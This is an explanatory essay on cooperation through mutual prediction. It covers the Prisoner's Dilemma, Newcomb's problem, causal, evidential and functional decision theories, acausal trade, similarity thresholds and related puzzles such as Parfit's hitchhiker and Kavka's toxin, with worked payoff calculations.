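# Cooperation through mutual prediction: acausal trade, expected observation and the alternative of direct verification

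## Background: being predicted in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation through mutual prediction is cooperation between agents who each expect the other to foresee what they will do. It requires no contract, past dealings or communication. Each agent cooperates because it thinks the other has already predicted its cooperation and would not have cooperated otherwise. The subject falls between decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It grew out of two puzzles, the Prisoner's Dilemma (1950) and Newcomb's problem (first published in 1969).

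### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosecutor makes the same offer to two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses will go free and the other will serve a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, yet both would prefer joint silence to joint confession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for the underlying game. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to help an audience of psychologists understand it.

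Game theorists reduce the story to two moves, cooperate and defect, and four payoffs. A player gets T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers that satisfy T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the game looks like this (your payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
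|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting raises your payoff from 2 to 3 if the other player cooperates, and from −1 to 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore "strictly dominates" cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

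With these numbers, each player is in effect deciding whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. If both do, each gains 2 overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a fitting example, in which Bill has a blue cap but would rather have a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would rather have a blue one. If each values the other's cap at three times their own, handing over a cap means losing 1 and giving the other person 3. Each is tempted to keep their own cap and receive the other's as well.

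The dominance argument uses remarkably little information. A player has to know its own payoffs and nothing at all about the person in the other cell, not even whether she is a stranger or a twin. Those who think that cooperation can be rational in a single round mostly attack the argument here. (Repeated play is a different matter. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report on an early experiment with the game, pointed out that players who cooperate over a hundred rounds do not thereby show that defecting in a single round would be a mistake.)

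### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied you, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

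The case for taking one box rests on expected value. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. The case for taking both is the dominance argument again. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and in either case the other box adds $1,000. Nozick sharpened this by imagining that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that somebody has been looking into it for a week. Whatever the onlooker sees, you would be $1,000 richer for taking both.

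People disagree about whether to take one box or both, and they tend to find the other side's view silly. For Gardner's 1974 magazine column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick went through the first 148 letters from readers of *Scientific American*. Of those readers, 89 favored one box, 37 favored both, and the rest recommended cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean toward taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both and 31.2% chose one.

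Much of the dispute is about what one can infer from the 99% figure. One of the letter-writers, the economist William Bamberger, objected that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average winnings of two groups of people, rather than what a given person would get from each choice. Nozick used an example to show why this might matter. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a scholarly bent. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing it would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the choice of career doesn't change who his father was. A one-boxer who agrees with Nozick needs to explain why the opaque box is different.

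One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. David Lewis, a leading two-boxer, took the title of his paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* from this taunt and stated the one-boxers' reasoning fairly in it: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Some also concede that anyone who expects to meet such a predictor should train himself beforehand to be a one-boxer, but they still maintain that taking only one box is a mistake once the boxes have been filled or left empty.

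### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Newcomb's predictor looks like science fiction, and that would be a good reason to ignore the whole business if the same structure did not turn up elsewhere. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that it does. His prisoners can each take or leave a thousand dollars. Each gets a million if, and only if, the other leaves his thousand. From one prisoner's side the problem has three parts:

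1. I am offered a thousand, to take or leave.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I do.
3. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two parts but replaces the third with "if and only if someone predicts that I leave my thousand". Lewis argues that the prediction need not come in advance, because all that matters is that my choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the money depends on some process from which a person could have predicted my choice. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of me in a replica of my predicament and watching what it does. The replica can be a poor one, because the two lines of reasoning conflict even when the process predicts only slightly better than chance. The most readily available rough replica of me is my fellow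 prisoner, who is in the same predicament. So each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction.

In the game where each player can pay 1 to give the other 3, Lewis's thousand corresponds to the 1 I keep by defecting, and his million corresponds to the 3 I receive if the other player pays. The ratio is only three to one, compared with Lewis's thousand to one, so the other player has to be a considerably better guide to my own choice than Lewis required.

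Lewis claimed that anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently like-minded partner, and that anyone who takes both boxes should defect. He did not mean this as an argument for cooperating, and he himself would defect however alike the prisoners were.

Not everyone equates the two problems. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, holds that defecting is right in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he considers closer to a simpler, "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem. The problems also differ in a way that isn't visible in their payoffs. Newcomb's predictor examines you and responds to what it finds, while Lewis's fellow prisoner merely happens to think as you do, without examining anyone. This doesn't affect Lewis's argument, but it matters a good deal for where an agent's confidence in its partner could come from.

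### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should consider only what its act causes. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. My choice cannot affect p, so cooperating is worth 3p − 1 to me and defecting is worth 3p. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. A follower of CDT therefore defects, even against a twin, and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation between twins as auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that one twin's cooperation is a sign that the other will cooperate but does not cause it.

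Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, including what the act indicates about others. Its followers use one probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and another given that the agent doesn't. With a perfect twin those are 1 and 0, so paying is worth 2 and refusing is worth 0. A follower of EDT cooperates with the twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But on the standard version of EDT, Nozick's ballplayer apparently should give up the career he prefers to receive better news about his genes. Some defenders' versions avoid this, but Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that the best-known repairs lead back to taking both boxes.

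Their own proposal belongs to a family of policy-based theories, in which the thing to choose is the output of a decision procedure, or a whole policy, instead of a single act. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, wherever that procedure or a model of it happens to run. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet if both work properly they cannot give different answers to the same sum. A twin runs the same procedure as I do, and a competent predictor contains a working model of it, so when I suppose that my procedure outputs "cooperate", I have to suppose the same output in both places. A disease gene computes nothing about my decision. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a lesion that causes both a love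 of smoking and lung cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless:

| | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a twin | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | take both boxes | defect | smoke |
| **EDT (standard)** | take one box | cooperate | refrain |
| **FDT** | take one box | cooperate | smoke |

Updateless decision theory, which began with Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, applies the idea to entire policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule compactly. Before looking at any input, the agent scores every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs by

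EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it implements f, and U(E) is how much it values that history. It finds the mapping with the highest score, then looks at its input and does what that mapping prescribes. Agreement with a twin or a predictor enters through M.

The theory in the bottom row of the table seems to combine the advantages of the others, but unlike them it requires you to judge whether the other party is running your decision procedure, running a model of it, or only correlated with you. This is easy for two identical calculators but hard for two strangers who have read some of the same books. Neal argues that even CDT recommends taking one box if the predictor works by simulating your thoughts in full, because you then cannot tell whether you are the original or the simulation, and your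 choice may determine what goes into the box.

### Acausal trade and ways of being sure

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each agent does what the other wants because it predicts the other will do likewise, with no contact between them. For example, two agents might each have plenty of something that only the other values. Each can give up 1 unit of value by its own measure to produce 3 by the other's. If both do so, both come out 2 ahead, although neither sees the other deliver. How a partner makes decisions matters as much as what it wants. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) argues that causal decision theorists will not cooperate in this situation, and that others would be foolish to cooperate with them because they would not reciprocate. Two evidential reasoners could cooperate if each thought they would probably reach the same decision.

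Ordinary traders get their assurance from enforcement or reputation, since a court may punish a cheat or the partner may refuse to deal again. Suppose the two players meet indefinitely and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation holds as long as each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once, and that in networks of players a small change in conditions can make cooperation collapse entirely.

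Direct verification means establishing how the other will act by examining or running its program, instead of inferring its behaviour from general knowledge. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes these two methods, reading the other's source code and observing its behaviour in a simulation. Humans can hardly do either to one another, but software can. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that people routinely copy software, so an AI agent may well face a copy or near-copy of itself. In the simplest scheme, each side submits a program that cooperates if the other's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both sides submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one.

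An agent can predict its partner without seeing the partner's program, by reasoning from what it knows about how such agents think, who made them and for what purpose, and how they have behaved before. This takes less work than inspecting the program and is sometimes the only option, but the prediction can be wrong. The agent also needs the partner to predict it correctly and to let its choice depend on that prediction.

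Newcomb's problem can involve either prediction or something closer to verification, depending on how accurate the predictor is. Neal argues that a predictor using statistical patterns and present-day means could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices, but that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If he is right, the almost infallible predictor of the original story is closer to a verifier, and prediction without such a simulation is only moderately accurate. An agent about to pay 1 to a partner it cannot reach would prefer to verify what the partner will do by reading its program. When it can't, the question is under what conditions a prediction can replace verification.

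## Work out what links the two choices and how strong the link must be

Nothing I do in my cell affects what you do in yours, so cooperating is worthwhile for me only if your choice is correlated with mine for some other reason. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives two possible reasons. In the similarity route, you reason much as I do, so whatever persuades me to cooperate will probably persuade you too. In the prediction route, you are predicting me, so if I cooperate, you will probably infer it and become more likely to cooperate in response.

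Similarity and prediction often occur together, since asking what you would do yourself is a decent way to predict someone else. But each can also occur alone. If two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, knowing only that they are copies, they choose alike even though neither has studied the other or can observe its choice. Finnveden restricts attention to such cases with a "no prediction" assumption, under which nothing Alice does can change what Bob believes about her, except that Bob's own choice gives him evidence about hers. Newcomb's problem can involve prediction alone. The predictor might be a statistical model fitted to thousands of earlier participants, which doesn't reason like me or face a similar choice. Its action depends on mine only because someone built it to act on its forecasts.

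Similarity and prediction can each link the two choices, but they fail in different ways. If the other agent is my twin, our choices are linked because we reason alike, even if he has no idea what I will do. A stranger who predicts my choice perfectly may still have no inclination to reward me for it.

### Superrationality and Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter (1985) gave the strongest form of the argument from similarity in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*. He argued that if reasoning alone dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to everyone, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, without communicating. So a group of ideal reasoners will either all cooperate or all defect, and since each of them is better off if all cooperate, they cooperate. Hofstadter called such reasoners "superrational".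 They must be rational, count on one another's rationality, count on the others counting on it, and so on.

A two-boxer can accept most of this. Perhaps all rational players do choose alike, and they all defect because defecting is rational. Hofstadter must also assume that, while I am still deciding, I may treat the rational choice as an open question and settle it by comparing a world of cooperators with a world of defectors. He admits that this is an odd sort of choosing, since pupils work out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choose the answer.

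He also tested the idea by writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single letter, C or D, which would serve as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter forbade the players to consult one another and asked for their reasons. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15 each.

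Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, and even the six who did are poor evidence for superrationality. Of the cooperators he names, one flipped a coin, one didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said, in effect, that he would sooner be swindled than be the swindler. None of these reasons relies on the players reasoning alike. Hofstadter later wished the letter had stressed how rational all the players were. That might have helped, but in wishing it he also conceded that being bright doesn't make a group of people superrational.

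Scott Buresh, the most instructive player, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. His forecast was excellent, but he then worked out that with six or seven cooperators, a defector would make about three times as much as a cooperator, so he defected. He used his own mind as a model of the others when predicting their choices, but treated those choices as independent of his own when deciding what to do. Hofstadter objects that treating the choices as independent favors defection whatever the forecast is.

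The result of a single game can't show how strong the link is. Each cooperator faced five cooperators among the other nineteen players and each defector faced six, but that gap of one would appear after any split that wasn't unanimous. To find out whether his friends' choices were linked, Hofstadter would have needed to run the game with many groups of twenty and check whether whole groups leaned toward cooperating or defecting.

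### The thresholds

Few partners are exact copies of each other, so we need to know how strong the link between their choices must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. We assume for now that an agent may count correlations in favor of an act, as in EDT.

Newcomb's problem is the easiest case. If the predictor is right with probability a whichever choice I make, taking one box is worth 1,000,000a dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000. Taking one box is worth more when a exceeds 50.05%. In Lewis's general form, the predictor's reliability must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one.

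In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose my partner predicts my move, is right with probability p, and copies whatever it predicts. Then

- cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S, and
- defecting is worth pP + (1 − p)T.

Cooperating is better when

p > (T − S) / (R − S + T − P).

With T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the right-hand side is 4/6, so my partner has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold, since r is 1/3 here. The calculation also applies to the similarity route if p is the chance that my partner chooses as I do.

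It is often handier to work with link strength, d, which is how much more likely you are to cooperate if I cooperate than if I defect:

d = Pr(you cooperate | I cooperate) − Pr(you cooperate | I defect).

For the partner just described, d = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p > 2/3 is the same condition as d > 1/3. If I cooperate, I give up 1 for certain and raise my chance of receiving 3 by d, so cooperating is worthwhile when 3d > 1. Finnveden gives the same condition for a game in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $3.

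| What cooperating costs me | What your cooperation gives me | Link needed (d) | Accuracy needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 55% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 75% |

Newcomb's problem is a misleading guide to how strong the link must be. Its prizes are so unequal that almost any predictor is accurate enough, but an ordinary exchange of favors requires a good one.

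Two agents can often make the same choice without their choices being linked. Suppose you and I each defect nine times out of ten, independently. We will make the same move 82% of the time, which is above 66.7%, but I can learn nothing about your choice from mine, so d is zero. Lewis's definition accounts for this by averaging the predictor's reliability given each choice. In this example, the reliability is 90% if I defect and 10% if I cooperate, so the average is 50%, the same as chance.

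The rule "3d exceeds 1" also depends on your cooperation being worth the same to me whether I cooperate or defect, as it is with these payoffs, where it is worth 3 either way. In symbols, T + S = R + P. The exchange of caps in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has this property too. Hofstadter's payoffs don't, so d alone can't determine which choice has the higher expected payoff. If my cooperating raises your chance of cooperating from 0 to 0.5, I expect $1.50 for cooperating and $1 for defecting, but if it raises your chance from 0.5 to 1, I expect $3 either way.

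Links need not be mutual. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks that her choice has a link of 0.5 with Bob's and none with Carol's. Bob thinks the same of Carol, and Carol of Alice. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. But if she sends money to Carol, that is evidence that Bob sends money to her, and her expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 dollars. So each of them should help the person who feels linked to them, even though they feel no link in return.

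None of this explains how to estimate d. Finnveden points out that Alice might have all the information she will ever get about her own and Bob's algorithms and still not know which conditional probabilities to assign. These are easy to assign for a perfect copy, but there is no agreed method for two programs that share half their design, so an agent's estimate of d is likely to be much less exact than the threshold of 1/3.

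### One-sided prediction is not enough

In the threshold calculation, the partner copied the move it predicted, which is a large assumption. Suppose instead that you foresee my move perfectly but are free to choose your own. If you foresee that I will cooperate, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If you foresee that I will defect, you get 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. So you defect in both cases. Your accuracy is 100%, but the link between our choices is zero, so I gain nothing by being predictable.

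Newcomb's predictor doesn't raise this difficulty, because it gains nothing by leaving the box empty for someone it expects to take one box, and by stipulation it rewards what it foresees. A fellow player needs a reason to do the same, and the obvious reason is that I can make predictions too. If I cooperate only when I expect you to match my move, a settled policy of matching earns you 2 and a settled policy of defecting earns you 0. Finnveden notes in passing that the other player may cooperate only if you can predict it and your cooperation is conditional on its own. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already applied Newcomb's assumption of predictability to both prisoners, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower. The alternative to giving the partner a reason is to bind it, so that it has to act on its forecast.

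The dilemma is so demanding because each player has to predict the other. In a trust game with the same stakes, only the first player does. I decide first whether to pay 1 so that you get 3. If I don't, the game ends and we both get 0. If I do, you see that I have paid and then decide whether to pay 1 so that I get 3. I should pay if I think the chance that you will reciprocate is above 1/3.

My prediction can also give you a reason to be trustworthy. Suppose I predict your behavior correctly with probability q and pay you only if I predict that you will reciprocate. An agent disposed to reciprocate then gets 2q on average, and one disposed to keep the money gets 3(1 − q), so you do better as a reciprocator if q is above 3/5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can watch the other, so you have to predict my move, and I have to predict how you will respond to your prediction.

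Twins don't have this problem, because if one starts to think it could safely exploit the other, the other is having the same thought.

### The similarity equilibrium

Between a twin and a stranger there is a whole range of partners, and groups can have more than two members. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cover these cases by changing one assumption in the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Take a symmetric game, meaning one that looks the same from every player's seat, and suppose that everyone plays the strategy s. Nash's test is whether any player would gain by switching to another strategy s′ while everyone else stays put. Kundu and colleagues suppose instead that when player i switches, each other player j switches in the same way with probability bᵢⱼ, and stays at s otherwise. If no player would gain from any switch on those terms, then s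 is a similarity equilibrium:

uᵢ(s, …, s) ≥ uᵢ(s′, with each other player j playing bᵢⱼs′ + (1 − bᵢⱼ)s).

The definition reduces to Nash equilibrium when every b is 0, because no player follows another's switch. When every b is 1, if one player switches, they all do, so the only equilibria are the symmetric outcomes that are best for everyone.

With the running payoffs, suppose we both defect and get 0. If I switch to cooperating, you switch too with probability b, so I expect 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, which beats 0 once b exceeds 1/3. Now suppose we both cooperate and get 2. If I switch to defecting, I expect 3(1 − b), which is less than 2 once b exceeds 1/3. So mutual defection is the only equilibrium below 1/3, and mutual cooperation is the only one above it. In games with T + S = R + P, the threshold is b* = (P − S)/(T − P). In other games the change can be gradual. If I apply the definition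 to Hofstadter's payoffs, the equilibrium rate of cooperation rises from zero at b = 1/4 to certainty at b = 2/3.

The threshold for b equals the threshold for d because b is a link strength, not an agreement rate. Confusing the two can reverse the decision. Suppose somebody tells me you are "60% similar" to me. If this means we make the same move 60% of the time whichever move I make, then d is 0.2 and I should defect. If it means you will copy my move with probability 0.6 and otherwise defect regardless, then d is 0.6 and I should cooperate. Most of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested adopted the second reading, and a few adopted the first.

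Kundu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for similarities short of 1. If every pair of players has the same similarity b, then in any similarity equilibrium player i's payoff falls short of what i would get under the best common strategy by at most

Rᵢ(1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where n is the number of players and Rᵢ is the gap between i's highest and lowest possible payoffs (not the R of mutual cooperation). The proof is short. If i switches to the best common strategy, everyone else comes along with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and if they don't, i does worse by Rᵢ at most. In the running game Rᵢ is 4, so at b = 0.9 two players can fall short by no more than 0.4. This is only a bound, since two players with b = 0.9 would in fact cooperate fully. But it weakens quickly as the group grows. With ten players and the same b, the possible shortfall is 61% of the whole range of payoffs.

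How much harder it is to cooperate in large groups depends on the game. In a public goods game, each player can put 1 unit into a pot, which is multiplied by α and shared equally among all n players. Contributing becomes the equilibrium once b exceeds (n − α)/(α(n − 1)). For α = 1.5, this threshold is 1/3 with two players, 1/2 with three and 0.63 with ten, and it levels off at 2/3. It rises because I get back a smaller share of my own contribution in a larger group, so I depend more on the others following me. Kundu and colleagues give another explanation for why language models did badly in this game, which is that if two co-players are each 50% similar to me, both will join me only 25% of the time. That is true, but it overstates the difficulty, because I still benefit if only one of them joins.

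That would be the right worry in a game that a single dropout can ruin, such as one Hofstadter describes, invented by his friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Nobody gains by pushing if the rest hold back, so this isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the others decide independently, I need to be about 89% sure that each of the other nineteen will hold back before I should do the same. Hofstadter thought the players' similarity could even make things worse, through what he called "reverberant doubt". If I waver slightly, I have to assume that everyone does, which gives me a reason to waver more.

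Some games have no similarity equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1, although every symmetric game with two players and two actions has one. Kundu and colleagues propose the similarity equilibrium as a description of how language models decide and leave open whether an ideal agent should decide that way.

### Is a correlation a reason to act?

Causal theorists object that all of these thresholds are irrelevant to the choice. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's defectors, lost a night's sleep over the letter because he wanted to cooperate and couldn't justify it: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Lewis would defect against even the closest replica of himself for the same reason.

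Hofstadter replies by imagining the other players' answers in sealed envelopes. Suppose the envelopes hold answers to the division problem, and I am about to seal my own answer of 49 when I notice a mistake and change it to 39. I then change my belief about what the other envelopes have contained all along, without imagining that the numbers in them change. Similarly, if some reasoning now leads me to defect, it has already led the others to defect. This shows that no backward causation is involved, but it doesn't yet resolve Nagel's difficulty, which was why I should act so as to improve my beliefs about the envelopes.

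Leslie (1991) goes further. He imagines a universe with two matching halves and an exact double of me in the other half. If I threw a stone, my double would throw one too. Leslie insists that a true double could not fail to do so, which makes my throw more than just good evidence of my double's. He calls this relation "quasi-causing" and holds that it is just as good as causation for guaranteeing that things get done, although it is not causation. He thinks Lewis's own paper contains the makings of this argument, but that Lewis declined to follow it.

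For exact doubles, I find it hard to see how the objection survives. The dominance argument compares my payoffs from cooperating and defecting while my double's move stays the same, but two of the four cases it considers can't happen, because in them we choose differently. But Leslie's reply relies on "could not fail to", and a partner with a link of 0.4 can easily fail to do as I do. With such a partner, I still have to ask whether good news is a reason to act, and neither side has persuaded the other much on that question.

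There is a way around it for designed agents. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), the players are two principals who each give an agent a policy. The agents see only a noisy score of how different the two policies are. In one example, each principal picks a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the score doesn't exceed that threshold. The score is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. The payoffs are those of the running example with 1 added to each.

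If both principals choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose I lower mine by a small amount x. My agent now defects with probability 2x, partly because its threshold is lower and partly because the policies now differ, and I gain 2x from this. But your agent also sees the difference and defects with probability x, which makes me lose 3x, so I end up worse off by x. Your agent's probability of defecting rises half as much as mine, so the link is in effect 1/2, which is above the 1/3 that these payoffs require.

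A causal decision theorist can accept every step of this, because my choice of threshold affects the score that your agent sees. Mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the principals, but mutual defection is one too. The arrangement also needs a score that both agents can believe, and it doesn't help an agent who is already in the cell and whose partner has no reading of its policy.

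### The tickle defence

Another objection accepts evidential reasoning but denies that any correlation remains once agents take their own motives into account. It began as a defence of EDT, which seemed to require Nozick's ballplayer to give up an academic career to get better news about his genes. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that the gene can affect the man's choice only through his beliefs and desires, and he can tell what those are. If he feels drawn to scholarship (the "tickle"), he already has the bad news, and choosing the career tells him nothing more about his genes. EDT therefore lets him have the career he prefers.

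The same reasoning threatens cooperation. Suppose that half of all pairs of players are warm and half are cold. In a warm pair each player cooperates nine times out of ten, in a cold pair one time out of ten, and within a pair the two decide independently. To an outsider the link looks strong. If one player cooperates, the other does so 82% of the time, and if one defects, the other cooperates 18% of the time. That makes d equal to 0.64, nearly twice what the running payoffs require. But suppose I notice that I am warm. Then my partner is warm too, and will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever I do, so cooperating is worth 1.7 to me and defecting is worth 2.7. The link came entirely from our shared temperament, so once I know mine, my choice gives me no further evidence about my partner's.

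My twin's choice is still correlated with mine after I have taken every tickle into account, because my twin starts from the same motives and goes through the same reasoning. Knowing my motives would remove the correlation if they settled what I was going to do and I could see that they did, but then I would have nothing left to deliberate about. While I am still working out what to do, knowing my motives doesn't tell me where my reasoning will end.

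A defender of the argument can say that a careful deliberator becomes surer of her choice as she deliberates, until she learns nothing new from the act. This is correct, but the link then disappears because of the arithmetic. Finnveden finds the same effect in the case of Alice and Carol. If Alice takes her own decision as given when she estimates how strongly Carol's choice is linked to hers, her estimate is zero whatever she decided, and neither has a reason to pay the other. He concludes that people shouldn't update on their own choice when estimating a link.

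The tickle defence therefore works against partners who merely share my background, but not against twins. The d that must exceed 1/3 is the link that remains after I account for everything I already know about my own leanings, and it may be very small even if my partner and I agreed often on past tests. Similarly, a predictor that knew only whether I was warm or cold would be right about me 90% of the time, but would give me no reason to cooperate once I knew that too. It would give me a reason only if it followed my reasoning to the end.

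## Check whether each agent would still cooperate when the moment comes

Even if you can follow all of my reasoning, you have to finish predicting my move before I act. By the time I act, your own move is settled, and with the running payoffs I gain 1 by defecting, whatever you chose. We can both work this out in advance. Unless something would stop me from defecting at that point, you will expect me to defect and will have no reason to cooperate. Wanting you to predict cooperation, or planning to cooperate, doesn't help if I would change my mind at the last minute.

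### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with specific numbers. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

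If she would pay on arrival, the driver gives her a lift 99% of the time, and paying for it adds $990 to her expected loss. The other 1% of the time, the driver misjudges her and leaves her behind, which adds $10,000, for a total of $10,990. If she wouldn't pay, the driver takes her only by mistake, and her expected loss is $990,000. Yet once she is at the cash machine, paying costs her $1,000 and gets her nothing.

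The driver could be much less perceptive than this. At these stakes, travellers who pay do better than those who don't as long as the driver is right more than 50.03% of the time. The traveller is in the same position as the second player in the trust game, but the first player there had to be a better judge because the stakes were less lopsided.

A follower of CDT won't pay, because she is already safe and paying causes nothing she wants. A follower of EDT won't pay either, because she already knows she is in the city and being $1,000 poorer would just be bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if these travellers can foresee this, neither can honestly tell the driver that she would pay, so the driver leaves them both to die. The driver doesn't need to think like the traveller for this to happen. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the traveller's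 decision function as an input to the driver's.

Many people feel that the traveller should pay, but they may feel it because she made a promise to someone who saved her life.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 that leaves out the promise and the gratitude. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks at midnight whether you have that intention, and if you do, the money is in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. Kavka rules out hypnosis, side bets and other tricks that would give you a separate reason to drink.

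The money is hard to win because you have to form the intention to drink. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and that in both cases drinking will only make you ill. The billionaire has given you a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that you can't intend to do what you know you will have no reason to do, however much somebody pays you for the intention.

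The puzzle also shows that the problem starts earlier than the hitchhiker case suggests. The traveller could promise sincerely in the desert and then give in to temptation at the cash machine, but Kavka's drinker never forms a sincere resolution at all. Likewise, if my only reason for resolving to cooperate is that you will then predict cooperation, that reason no longer applies once you have made your prediction, and you will notice this if you can follow my reasoning.

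### Seeing what the other has done

A variant of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, separates the decision theories more clearly. Both boxes are transparent, and you see $1,000 in the first and $1 million in the second. The predictor put the $1 million there only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000. A follower of CDT takes both, as in the original problem. A follower of EDT also takes both, although she would take only one if the box were opaque. In that case, leaving the $1,000 would be good evidence that the other box held $1,000,000, but here she can already see what it holds.

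A follower of FDT takes one box. She reasons that the predictor has modelled the procedure she runs on seeing a full box. If that procedure outputs "take one", she finds the million 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time she finds an empty box and takes the $1,000, so her expected value is $990,010. If the procedure outputs "take both", she gets $1,001,000 when the predictor errs and $1,000 otherwise, for an expected value of $11,000. Updateless decision theory gives the same answer.

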